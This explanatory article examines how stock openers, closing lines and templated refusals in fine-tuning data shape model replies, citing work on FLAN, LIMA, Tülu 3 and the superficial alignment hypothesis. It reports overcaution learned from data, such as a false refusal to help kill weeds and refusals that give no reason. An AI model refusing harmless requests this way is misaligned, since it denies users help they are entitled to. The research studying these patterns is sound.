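# Stock opening phrases in demonstration data and what fine-tuned models learn from them

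## What are stock openers, and how do they get into training data?

A stock opener is a word or short phrase, such as "Certainly!" or "Great question!", that a language model uses to begin reply after reply, whatever the user has asked. Stock openers are the most visible kind of boilerplate, the text and formatting that recur across replies. Other kinds include closing lines ("I hope this helps!"), disclaimers ("As an AI language model, ..."), formulaic refusals, and fixed layouts. Much boilerplate comes from demonstration data, the pairs of prompts and example replies on which developers train a model to behave as an assistant. Developers sometimes try to suppress boilerplate directly. *BLEUBERI* (2025), a paper on training models to follow instructions, points out that Anthropic's standing instructions for an earlier version of Claude told it to avoid beginning a reply with "Certainly".

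Here are three records of the sort such data contain, invented for illustration:

| Kind of repetition | Prompt | Example reply |
|---|---|---|
| Stock opener | How do I get candle wax out of a tablecloth? | Certainly! Here are some steps you can follow. Let the wax harden, scrape it off, then ... I hope this helps! |
| Fixed refusal sentence | How do I kill the weeds between my paving stones? | I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request. |
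| Templated task | Premise: The café shuts at noon on Sundays. Hypothesis: The café is open on Sunday evenings. Does the premise imply the hypothesis? OPTIONS: yes, maybe, no | no |

One record like these does little harm, but thousands with the same wording cause problems. The candle-wax opener would fit any how-to question. The refusal about weeds is a false refusal, because the request is harmless and only the word "kill" makes it look harmful. In the café record, a person wrote the frame once and a program inserted the two sentences, as it could for any other pair.

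### How a base model becomes an assistant

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. A developer first trains the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. A base model can continue a text, but it does not reliably answer questions. It may follow a question with another question, because many web pages are lists of questions.

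Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) supplies the habit. The developer takes the base model and raises the probability that it gives to each token of the example reply. For a prompt *q* and an example reply with tokens *o*₁ to *o*ₜ, training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

where π is the probability that the model, with its current parameters θ, assigns to the next token given the prompt and the reply up to that point. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) shows the usual way of applying it. The researchers turned each example into a transcript with a system message (the developer's standing instructions), a user message and an assistant message, and they masked everything except the assistant's tokens, so that the prompt shaped the prediction but contributed no loss of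 its own. The sum gives every reply token the same weight. "Certainly" counts for as much as the token that carries the answer.

Other stages usually follow SFT. In preference training, people or another model pick the better of two replies to the same prompt, and the developer trains the model to favour the kind they picked. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. The reward might come from a program that checks a maths answer. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studies Tülu 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI that went through all three stages and whose training data is public. Only SFT trains the model to reproduce someone else's text word for word, so boilerplate in demonstration data can carry over directly into the model's replies.

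A model also needs to tell who is speaking, so developers use a chat template, a fixed arrangement of markers around the turns of a conversation. Meta's Llama 2, for example, has one pair of markers for the system message and another around the whole user turn. The reply begins right after the last marker. *TuCo* (2025), a paper on measuring the effects of fine-tuning, includes prompts in this format. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a Meta base model on just 1,000 examples and added a special token to mark the end of each turn.

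The words in these markers seem to matter little, even though "assistant" already suggests how to behave. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes models trained on replies alone, with no prompts, which won 43.3% of comparisons against ordinarily fine-tuned models. When the user and assistant markers were relabelled as plain A and B, the figure was still 41.8%. The template places every example reply directly after the same marker, so an opener that many replies share always appears in the same position.

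### Where the repetition comes from

People who write many demonstrations by hand usually work from a guideline that includes examples. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, measured how far patterns in such examples carry over into the finished data. For each of 14 crowdsourced language-understanding benchmarks, they found the most common word pattern in the guideline's examples and searched the dataset for it. In Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, about 36% of the guideline's examples and 59% of the crowdworkers' questions asked for a name in the form "What is the name ...". Across all 14 benchmarks, the dominant pattern covered about 73% of guideline examples and 61% of the collected items. The guidelines held only about eight examples on average, so a shared phrase was easy to spot and copy.

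Some tasks call for certain phrasings, so a dataset about how long events last will contain a lot of "how long". But Parmar and colleagues found that in two of the datasets, the dominant pattern became substantially rarer when the guideline contained no examples. This is decent evidence that the examples caused the repetition. The evidence concerns questions, so extending it to assistants' replies is an inference.

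*LIMA* deliberately made some of its example replies uniform. Zhou and colleagues wrote 200 of the 1,000 replies themselves, aiming for a single tone, and opened many of them by acknowledging the question before answering it. They took another 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, where articles typically begin "This article ...", and changed that beginning to "The following answer ...". That edit alone could give up to a fifth of the dataset the same first three words. They wanted consistency because, in preliminary experiments, the acknowledge-then-answer format generally improved the model's performance, perhaps, they suggest, by helping it reason in steps.

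Older research datasets introduced more mechanical repetition. By 2021 there were hundreds of labelled datasets for particular tasks, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and writing a comparable set of instructions from scratch would have taken substantial resources. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) instead converted 62 of these datasets into instructions to train a model called FLAN. They wrote ten templates by hand for each dataset, and a program picked one at random for each example. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, so a film-review dataset might also produce requests to write a review. They capped each dataset at 30,000 examples, so each template for a large dataset was used roughly 3,000 times. For classification tasks, they also added the word OPTIONS and a list of the permitted answers, as in the café record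 above.

The Public Pool of Prompts (P3) did the same by open call. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) reports 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets, from 36 contributors. Each prompt has an input template, which turns the raw data into a question such as "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?", and a target template, which turns the label into a reply, here "yes", "maybe" or "no". Most datasets had only five to ten prompts, according to *PromptSource* (2022), which describes the tool contributors used.

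The researchers who built these collections knew that repetition was a risk and tried to reduce it. Sanh and colleagues encouraged contributors to vary their style, and found that training on more prompts per dataset raised median performance on unseen tasks and made it less sensitive to wording. But most of that variety is in the question. In a classification task, the reply still comes from a short fixed list, and only the reply counts toward the loss.

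P3 and FLAN predate ChatGPT and are now mainly of historical interest as datasets, but their frames stayed in use because later collections included earlier ones. The 2022 edition of FLAN combined the original with P3 and another large collection, Super-Natural Instructions. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) report in *The Flan Collection* that the combined dataset has 1,836 tasks and 15 million examples.

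From late 2022, many developers turned to a cheaper method and had an existing model write the replies. Self-Instruct, an early dataset generated by OpenAI's GPT-3, has 82,612 records according to *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025). Every reply from such a teacher model carries some of that model's own style. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to identify which model wrote a given reply. Among five chat assistants, their classifier was right 97.1% of the time, where guessing would score 20%. From the first token alone, it was still right about 50% of the time. ChatGPT's replies favoured "Certainly" and "Below is", while Claude's tended to refer back to the prompt with phrases like "According to the text".

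Fine-tuned models also pick up the style of the model that wrote their training data. Sun and colleagues had two different models answer the same prompts from UltraChat, a dialogue dataset, and fine-tuned one base model separately on each set of answers. A classifier could tell the two fine-tuned models apart with 98.9% accuracy. When they instead trained two different base models on the same ChatGPT-written dialogues, accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%. Neither experiment isolates openers from the rest of a model's style, but together they are strong evidence that models trained on one teacher's replies come to share a style.

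Examples of reasoning have stock openers too. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) reports that "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in one stage of the training data for the open model Olmo-3-7B. Some developers now consider the teacher's style when choosing among its replies. For coding prompts, *SimCT* (2026) sampled eight replies from the teacher, ran them against tests and kept the shortest that passed, partly to limit "incidental teacher-specific style".

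Text from other models can get into training data even when a project wants only human writing. OpenAssistant, a volunteer effort whose first release has 161,443 messages, discouraged contributors from pasting in such text and banned those it caught. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) reports that the organisers also searched for phrases such as "as a large language model" and removed the messages that contained them, but acknowledges that some model-written text will have slipped through.

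Finally, developers usually merge many datasets, each built for a single purpose and often in a single style. The mixture can look varied even when every part is repetitive. Tülu 3's SFT data contain about 940,000 examples from many such datasets, and Murray and colleagues count over 100,000 that pair a two-part maths question with the closing line "I hope it is correct".

A developer who merges datasets also takes on refusals they didn't choose, including any that follow an earlier chatbot's policy. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) gathered refusals from public post-training datasets. They took 4,894 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, 1,315 from OpenOrca, 884 from a set of shared ChatGPT conversations, and just 27 from Dolly, which has about 15,000 records. These counts don't show how common refusals are in each dataset,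 because the datasets differ greatly in size and the method searched for text that resembled known refusals, then sampled from what it found.

Demonstration data cannot explain every opener. *BLEUBERI* trained models with reinforcement learning, rewarding replies that shared words and phrases with a reference answer. After this training, a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family began 51.6% of its replies with "Certainly!", and a larger one began 27.1% that way. The word appeared in under 1% of the reference answers and was rare in the Qwen models' replies before this training. Llama models trained the same way did not start using the opener. The Qwen models' earlier training data may be the cause, but the experiments did not establish that.

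### Harmless repetition, and repetition that makes a decision

Much boilerplate is harmless. Readers benefit when recipes always list the ingredients first, and a company may reasonably want its assistant to keep one tone. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) describes a pattern for the sequence of moves in a comforting reply. The pattern matched 88% to 92% of the replies from three language models, and those replies were well liked. It also matched 61% of the replies that people wrote, so people comfort one another in fairly predictable ways too.

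Repetition is different when the repeated words stand in for a decision, such as whether to agree, refuse, or work through a problem before answering. Models write from left to right, and each token depends on the ones before it, so a reply that begins "Certainly!" accepts the request before addressing its merits. Deleting a phrase is a rough test of whether it stands in for a decision. The candle-wax instructions are just as good without "Certainly!", but the reply about weeds is empty without its fixed sentence, because that sentence was the whole decision. The test can miss cases, since the same "Certainly!" before an answer to a question with a false premise may well have helped produce the error.

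This second kind is the main concern, because a model can learn the sentence without learning when it applies. *Large language models for mental health* (2024) describes training pairs generated by fixed rules, such as one that answers "I am thinking of quitting my antidepressants" with "Thank you for sharing that with me." The reply is polite, but it leaves out any warning, question or suggestion to see a doctor without anyone having decided that it should. Stock refusals similarly obscure why a request was declined. von Recum and colleagues separate requests that a model *cannot* fulfil, for lack of skill or information, from those it *should not* fulfil, for reasons such as law or privacy. "I can't assist with that" fits both. When four annotators sorted 501 refusals by reason, they agreed unanimously on a single category in only 27% of cases. The researchers had deliberately chosen unusual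 examples, which lowers the figure, but they also attributed the disagreement to refusals that gave no reason.

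## Why does fine-tuning pick up repeated phrases so quickly?

A repeated phrase is the easiest part of an example reply for a model to learn. Instructions for removing candle wax may appear once in a dataset, while "Certainly!" can appear thousands of times, always right after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Each appearance makes the model more likely to start a reply with that word, by an amount that depends on the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss.

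### How the loss sets the rate of a phrase

The SFT loss over a dataset is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to each token of each example reply. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A token with probability 1 adds 0 nats, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6.

Suppose that *k* out of *n* replies begin "Certainly!", and that the model cannot tell the *n* prompts apart, so it gives the opener the same probability *p* every time. If all other beginnings count as one alternative, the loss on that choice is

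$$\ell(p) = -k\ln p-(n-k)\ln(1-p)$$

The loss is lowest at *p* = *k*/*n*, where its slope, −*k*/*p* + (*n*−*k*)/(1−*p*), is zero. Training therefore pushes the model toward using the phrase exactly as often as it occurs in the data. If the model can distinguish two kinds of prompt, the same holds within each kind.

Suppose a dataset has 800 replies to coding prompts and 200 to other prompts. "Certainly!" opens 720 of the coding replies and 20 of the others, and the base model would open 1% of its replies this way.

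| State of the model | Rate on coding prompts | Rate on other prompts | Average loss on the choice (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.41 |
| Uses the opener, cannot detect coding prompts | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Uses the opener, detects coding prompts | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

Using the phrase at its overall rate of 740 in 1,000 replies, whatever the prompt, lowers the loss by 2.84 nats per reply. Learning which prompts it goes with lowers the loss by only another 0.25. A model can therefore get more than nine-tenths of the reduction without learning when the phrase is appropriate, which is a reason to expect it to learn the phrase first and when to use it later, if at all.

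The model can lower its loss by the remaining 0.25 nats if it finds a feature of the prompt that predicts the opener. That feature might be the subject, but it might also be a pasted block of code or the word "Python", and even a poor cue gives part of the reduction. If "Python" appeared in half of the coding prompts and nowhere else, a model relying on it would give the opener a probability of 0.90 on those prompts and 0.63 on the rest, with a loss of about 0.52 nats. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on how training examples change a model's predictions, lists overfitting to spurious patterns among the hazards of fine-tuning.

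The software that picks the tokens can make the phrase even more frequent. If a model has learned to give "Certainly!" a probability of 0.74 as the opening, and the software always picks the most probable token, every reply will open with it. Sampling in proportion to the probabilities would keep the rate at 74%, but many systems first use a setting called temperature to make likely tokens even more likely. At the temperature of 0.7 that Zhou and colleagues used to test LIMA, the rate would be at least about 82%.

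These minimum losses apply only if the model cannot recognise individual prompts. With repeated passes over a small dataset, it may memorise them, and the loss can then fall further without any improvement on new prompts. Zhou and colleagues made 15 passes over their 1,000 examples. They found that perplexity, which is computed from the loss, did not track the quality of the replies, so they chose by hand from the versions of the model saved between the fifth and tenth passes.

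The loss explains where training ends up. How one example affects replies to other prompts is a separate matter, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on false refusals, uses an equation for it that builds on earlier work by Ren and Sutherland. Training on prompt *q* with first token *y* changes the prediction for another prompt *q*′ by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid q') \approx -\eta\,\mathcal{A}(q')\,\mathcal{K}(q',q)\,\mathcal{G}(q,y)$$

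Here η is the step size, G measures the model's error on the training example, K measures how much a parameter change that affects one prompt also affects the other, and A depends on the current prediction for *q*′. Both G and K probably help the model learn a shared opener quickly. The error points the same way in every example that contains the phrase, and K is likely to be large at the first position because the same marker precedes every reply. Answer tokens differ between examples, so their effects partly cancel. As the model's rate of using the phrase approaches the rate in the data, the errors average out to zero and training stops raising the phrase's probability.

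### Where fine-tuning changes a model most

The first detailed measurements of these changes date from 2023 and 2024, and most used Llama 2 models, which are now long out of date. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had a tuned model answer 1,000 prompts, always taking the most probable token. At each position in a reply, they gave the base model the same prompt and the reply so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token.

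Llama-2-7B ranked the token its chat version chose first at 77.7% of positions, and in the top three at 92.2%. Two other pairs of models gave similar results. The chosen tokens outside the top three were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "Great", "Here", "However" and "sorry". The models differed most at the start of the reply. Soon after the fifth token, the tuned model's choice was on average among the base model's top five.

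This method favors the base model, because from the second token onward that model is continuing a reply that the tuned model began. Lin and colleagues point out that an opening like "Thank you for asking! The" is enough for a base model to continue with a fluent answer. Their result is strong evidence that the opening matters, but weaker evidence that the two models would write similar replies independently.

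They also tested base models without fine-tuning, putting a system prompt and three example exchanges before each question. The example replies affirmed the query, listed points in detail and closed with an engaging summary. On their own test, strong base models prompted this way matched or beat some of their tuned counterparts. If three examples can bring out the assistant style, the base model must already be able to produce it. Fine-tuning then only has to make the style more probable, which takes far less training than teaching it from scratch.

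The tuning method affects how concentrated the changes are. Full fine-tuning adjusts all or most of the model's parameters, whereas low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes them and trains a small set of added matrices. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) applied both methods to base models and measured how far each tuned model's predictions had shifted from the original's. They measured the first 5% of tokens in each sentence separately (one token in a twenty-token sentence). LoRA mainly changed how sentences begin, and its effect fell sharply after that. Full fine-tuning changed predictions more, and more evenly across the sentence. Training on 52 or 326 times as many examples had a negligible effect on how far LoRA shifted the model's predictions.

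The fully tuned models also copied content. Ghosh and colleagues had reviewers trace false or unhelpful phrases back to the tuning data. The reviewers matched 87% of a sample from fully tuned models to training examples about similar concepts, compared with 13.9% for LoRA models. One fully tuned model, asked what causes the northern lights, answered with a list of places to see them, which it had taken from a training record. A string search also found about 81% of the words at strongly shifted positions somewhere in the tuning data, but that figure means little without a comparison, since common words appear in any large dataset.

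Both methods ran at the same learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* used a rate one-fifth as large for full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B, chosen by manual search. So some of the difference between the two methods may come from using too high a learning rate for full fine-tuning.

If the step from base model to assistant is mostly a matter of style, a person might be able to write it down. The researchers behind *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* tried this with three rules, which multiplied the base model's token probabilities:

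- raise the probability of ending the reply as it gets longer
- change the probabilities of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts throughout, for example lowering "I" and "We", with which the base model often began mistaken refusals
- penalise any token that the reply has already used

With these rules and no training, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons against a version fine-tuned on the LIMA data, up from 2.4% for the plain base model. That is about half the 50% that would indicate parity, so the rules reproduce part of the effect of fine-tuning. Removing the first, second or third rule lowered the win rate to 10.4%, 16.3% or 14.3%, respectively. The researchers tuned the rules by hand on separate prompts, and they acknowledge that only one of the three sample replies they print is a good answer.

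When the same researchers fine-tuned models on one narrow task at a time, fixed phrases from the training data appeared in unrelated replies. A model trained only on maths word problems could answer general questions in ordinary prose, but it still ended with four hash signs and a number, as its training data did. A model trained only on recipes, which all began with a hyphenated list of ingredients, put a hyphen at the start of its answer about how US states got their names. The arithmetic above suggests that this happened because every training reply had the same ending or first character, so the model had no examples from which to learn when to leave it out.

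In the most extreme case, a model trained on records of chess games responded to almost everything with chess moves and followed instructions no better than the base model. The researchers suspect this was partly because most games begin with one of a handful of moves.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Results like these seemed to support the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues had proposed with LIMA in 2023. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, the stage that produces the base model. Alignment, by which they mean the later training that makes the model an assistant, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

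The main evidence in LIMA was that 1,000 examples produced an assistant that was competitive for its time. Human judges rated the model's replies as good as or better than GPT-4's on 43% of 300 test prompts, and as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, on 65%. Only 13 training examples showed a partial or full refusal of a harmful or malicious prompt, yet the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. Adding 30 dialogues to the training data greatly improved its conversations over several turns. These results show that a model can learn a manner of replying from very little data. They are weaker evidence about skills, because most of the test was open-ended conversation, where manner matters a lot.

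*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tested tasks with checkable answers. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on increasing numbers of examples, up to 10,000 for coding. Accuracy *P* followed a power law in the number of examples *D*, *P* ∝ *D*^(1/*b*), so each extra example helped less but accuracy kept improving. They also used GPT-4o to classify the models' mistakes. Style and format errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling with more data.

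They also showed how easily a judge can confuse the two. With a limit of 1,000 examples, they trained one Llama-3-8B model on the LIMA data and another on school maths problems. On the maths benchmark GSM8K, the LIMA model got 14.7% right and the maths model 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their replies to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA model's in 84.4% of cases and the maths model's in 0.24%.

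This is good evidence against the broad hypothesis that a few examples are enough for any task, but it supports the narrower point that models learn format first and from few examples. Raghavendra and colleagues agree that improvement in style levels off quickly, but they object to treating that as the end of learning.

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure directly how much of alignment is superficial. They froze a base Llama 2 model except for its output layer, which converts the model's internal state into a score for each token, and trained that layer to imitate the chat version. Training only this layer can favour some words over others, but it cannot change how the model combines information from earlier in the text.

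The retrained layer removed nearly all the difference between the base and chat models in the first ten or so tokens of a reply, where they differed most. Later differences were harder to remove. The layer also eliminated unsafe replies on the test, which fits other evidence that safety training mostly affects early tokens. It recovered an average of 58% of the chat model's gain in maths and 78% of its gain in truthfulness.

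In one example, a question about a bakery bill, the modified model began "To find the total cost", as the chat model did, and correctly worked out three subtotals of $204, $160 and $330. It then added them up to $894 instead of $694. It had learned the layout of a worked solution but not the chat model's reliability at arithmetic. The comparison covers all of the chat model's post-training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the percentages don't describe SFT alone.

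Part of this dispute comes from the vagueness of words like "knowledge" and "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a length. For a task *T*, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

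This is the length of the shortest program that gets the model to the target. A program may contain a prompt, some trained weights or a compressed set of training examples. The hypothesis is then that, with a pretrained model, short programs are enough for many tasks that would otherwise need long ones.

The programs Vergara-Browne and colleagues found were often very short. One of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the open model Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, a benchmark on which the three unmodified pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program about 280 times as long, 151 kilobytes, raised Olmo's score only to 78.4%. The smaller SmolLM3 needed about 6.2 gigabytes before its maths score stopped improving. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this pattern to answer Raghavendra and colleagues: a short program can produce a large first gain even if the last few points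 require a very long one. They also reject Chen and colleagues' test, because retraining the output layer gave neither short programs nor high scores. The program lengths they report are upper bounds, since nobody can compute the shortest possible program.

Their method of storing training examples also helps explain why boilerplate takes so few bits to encode. The program compresses each batch of examples using the model's own predictions, then trains the model on that batch. A token with probability *p* takes roughly −log₂ *p* bits, which is its SFT loss expressed in bits. At the 1% starting rate in the invented dataset, "Certainly!" would take 6.6 bits. Once the model gives it a probability of 0.90, it would take 0.15 bits. Repeating the phrase then adds almost no information, whereas an unfamiliar fact still takes many more bits.

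SFT may also teach more than style. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that sufficiently good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced on its own. The maths results of Raghavendra and colleagues fit that view, although we can't tell from a benchmark score alone whether a model has learned a new skill or is using an old one more reliably.

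### What recent studies of SFT add

More fine-tuning can also make a model less accurate once it has learned the format. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, trained five Llama models on short factual questions, mostly about places. Accuracy peaked at 240 examples, or 30 updates at their batch size. With 1,920 examples, it was up to 14 points lower. The drop was steepest when the training questions were ones the base model had never answered correctly.

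Ye and colleagues then restored the most-changed parameters to their original values. They could reverse up to 90% of the updates without harming accuracy, and in some cases accuracy rose by more than 10 points. Plausibly, the model needed only a little training to learn to give a short, direct answer, and much of the rest interfered with facts it already had. This explanation fits the task unusually well, because each answer is a few words long and the model either has the fact or doesn't.

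*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) found large changes inside a model early in training. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, and tracked its internal state with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that state down into features people can try to interpret. On a logical-inference task, the overall state in a late layer still had a similarity of 0.96 out of 1 to the original after 2,000 examples. But the similarity of the features fell to 0.74 after 400 examples and 0.56 after 2,000. An early layer changed much less.

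Large changes near the output are weak evidence that the model is relearning which words to use. The Gemma model had already been instruction-tuned, and Chopra's measurements used an autoencoder made for the model before the new training. Such tools can become less accurate after fine-tuning, so part of the drop may be measurement error.

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent correction to the 2023 account. It compared SFT of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning that rewards verifiably correct answers, using long replies to competition maths problems. Two versions trained with reinforcement learning made almost the same predictions as the base model at most positions, more than 83% in one and more than 98% in the other. SFT changed the predictions at many more positions, and the differences were larger throughout the reply.

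The difference from Lin and colleagues' results is partly due to the measure. Their figures of 77.7% and 92.2% depend only on how the base model ranked the chosen token, while Meng and colleagues compared the probabilities themselves, which can shift a good deal while the top token stays the same. SFT can also be expected to change predictions at more tokens than reinforcement learning, because it pushes the model equally toward every token of someone else's reply, unless the developer reweights the loss. Reinforcement learning works on the model's own replies. Both methods still changed predictions more near the start of the reply than in the middle. Meng and colleagues link the early changes to high-level choices about how to proceed.

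## How does a phrase or format get tied to the wrong prompts?

In the invented dataset of coding prompts, a model could learn to open with "Certainly!" whenever the prompt contained the word "Python". Real datasets contain many such misleading cues, and a model that relies on one can seem to work well until the cue appears in a different kind of prompt.

### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real-world use. An image classifier may recognise cows on grass but not on a beach, because grass predicted "cow" in its training photos. Another system detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from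 a metal token on the scan, and used the pneumonia rate there to make its predictions.

To show how this happens, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three cues could separate them: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned to use position. It classified new pictures with the same arrangement correctly, but when the shapes moved, it did no better than guessing. Exposing a shortcut like this requires test pictures in which the cue no longer predicts the right answer, and a random sample from the same collection would not have included any.

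Text datasets have shortcuts too. For SNLI, a dataset about logical inference, crowdworkers read a photo caption and wrote three sentences: one that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier to sort these sentences into the three classes without seeing the caption. It scored 67.0%, while always guessing the most common class would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, which covers more kinds of text, it scored about 53%, against a baseline of about 35%.

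The crowdworkers' habits explain this. They often made a sentence false by adding a word like "no" or "nobody", and made it uncertain by adding a purpose. In the guideline's example about two dogs running through a field, the true sentence was "There are animals outdoors". "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most typical of true sentences in the finished dataset. Parmar and colleagues later measured this kind of copying from examples across 14 benchmarks. In SNLI, the copied words also indicated the correct answer.

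Models that did see the caption seem to have used the same cues. The best of the three models that Gururangan and colleagues tested was right on 93.4% of the items that the classifier had solved without the caption, and on 72.7% of the rest. Some of the remaining items may simply have been harder, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much the model relied on those cues.

These habits skewed how often each word appeared with each class in SNLI, but they didn't make any single sentence wrong. That makes the problem difficult to fix by deleting examples. If a developer removed every false sentence containing "no", the word would remain in the other two classes, and its presence would then suggest that a sentence was not false. Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing the words across classes instead.

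Model-written data also has this problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) describes the same test on inference data from three language models, and classifiers again did well when given only the written sentence. A classifier trained on one model's sentences also did better on other models' data than on SNLI, so the models may produce some of the same patterns.

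### Why demonstrations leave the boundary open

In SNLI, every input has a correct label, and a researcher can check whether a rule produces it. Murray and colleagues point out that demonstration data is less complete, because it shows that a behaviour should occur but rarely shows exactly when it should and shouldn't. Suppose a dataset contains questions of the form "When did X invent Y?", where X never invented Y, and every example reply denies the invention. A model that denies only false inventions has the same loss as one that denies every invention in that form, because the dataset has no questions about real inventions, where the two models would differ.

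The model's reply to a question about a true invention then depends on how much training on one prompt changes its predictions for another, which is the factor K in the equation for learning dynamics. This effect is likely to be large between two questions that differ only in the names. So the model may extend the denial to true inventions even if no training example does.

Fine-tuning data can also fail to show where a convention about quality stops applying. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) is a benchmark of instructions that go against what such data usually contain. Code in the data, for example, tends to have thorough comments, so the benchmark includes requests for working code with no comments. Other items ask for deliberate typing errors or wrong answers.

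Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) showed in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that an arbitrary cue can completely control a behaviour. They put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each of 375 multiple-choice questions, then fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on 1,500 example exchanges made from them. Half of the replies began "I am Alice", answered correctly under tag A and refused under tag B. The other half began "I am Bob" and did the opposite. After training, the model used each name about half the time.

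They then applied reinforcement learning to questions with tag A only, rewarding correct answers. The model began to reply as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy under tag A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original Gemma's 65%, but its accuracy on the same questions under tag B fell from 40% to zero. Training on tag B had the opposite effect. The model could still answer the questions, since changing the tag restored its accuracy.

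Barzdukas and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and saw the same pattern. They built the fault into the data on purpose, so their result shows that a tag can switch a whole way of answering on and off, but not how often this happens with ordinary data.

### A closing line in Tülu 3

Tülu 3's training data is public, so it provides evidence about ordinary data. The developers' report, *Tulu 3* (2024), lists 19 sources for the SFT data, including 107,276 coding prompts from Evol CodeAlpaca and 10,983 prompts from CoCoNot, which teaches the model when not to comply. Murray and colleagues call such sources "chunks", each with its own purpose and incidental style. When a model learns to connect that style with the behaviour the chunk is meant to teach, they call it "chunky post-training".

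Even if counts show that a prompt feature and a behaviour often occur together in the data, the model may not have learned to connect them. Researchers can test this by editing the data and retraining the model, which shows whether the data cause the habit. They can also edit the prompts without changing the model, which shows what triggers the habit. Murray and colleagues did both, but not for every habit they describe.

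The clearest case is the closing line "I hope it is correct". In the Tülu 3 data, 93% of replies to maths prompts with parts numbered "1." and "2." contain it, and so do replies to prompts labelled "Role A" and "Role B". Because the line does not affect whether the answer is right, researchers can study the habit without having to separate it from a real skill.

Murray and colleagues trained a grid of models on different amounts of this maths data, some with the closing line and some with it deleted, then gave them new two-part maths questions. When no training example contained the line, the models never wrote it, so it did not come from the base model. Otherwise, how often they wrote it depended on the mix of examples, as expected from the arithmetic of the loss.

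This is strong evidence that the data caused the habit, but weaker evidence about what triggers it, because the test prompts were all two-part maths questions. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, independently found the same habit and studied what triggers it. They identified five prompt features associated with the phrase in the data, then wrote new prompts with different combinations of those features.

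Problems with several parts and a character in their story triggered the phrase, even in some coding questions. Prompts with one part and no character did so less often. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta made from the same base model with its own post-training, never used the phrase. So the trigger included these two incidental features of how the problems were written, and was not maths as such.

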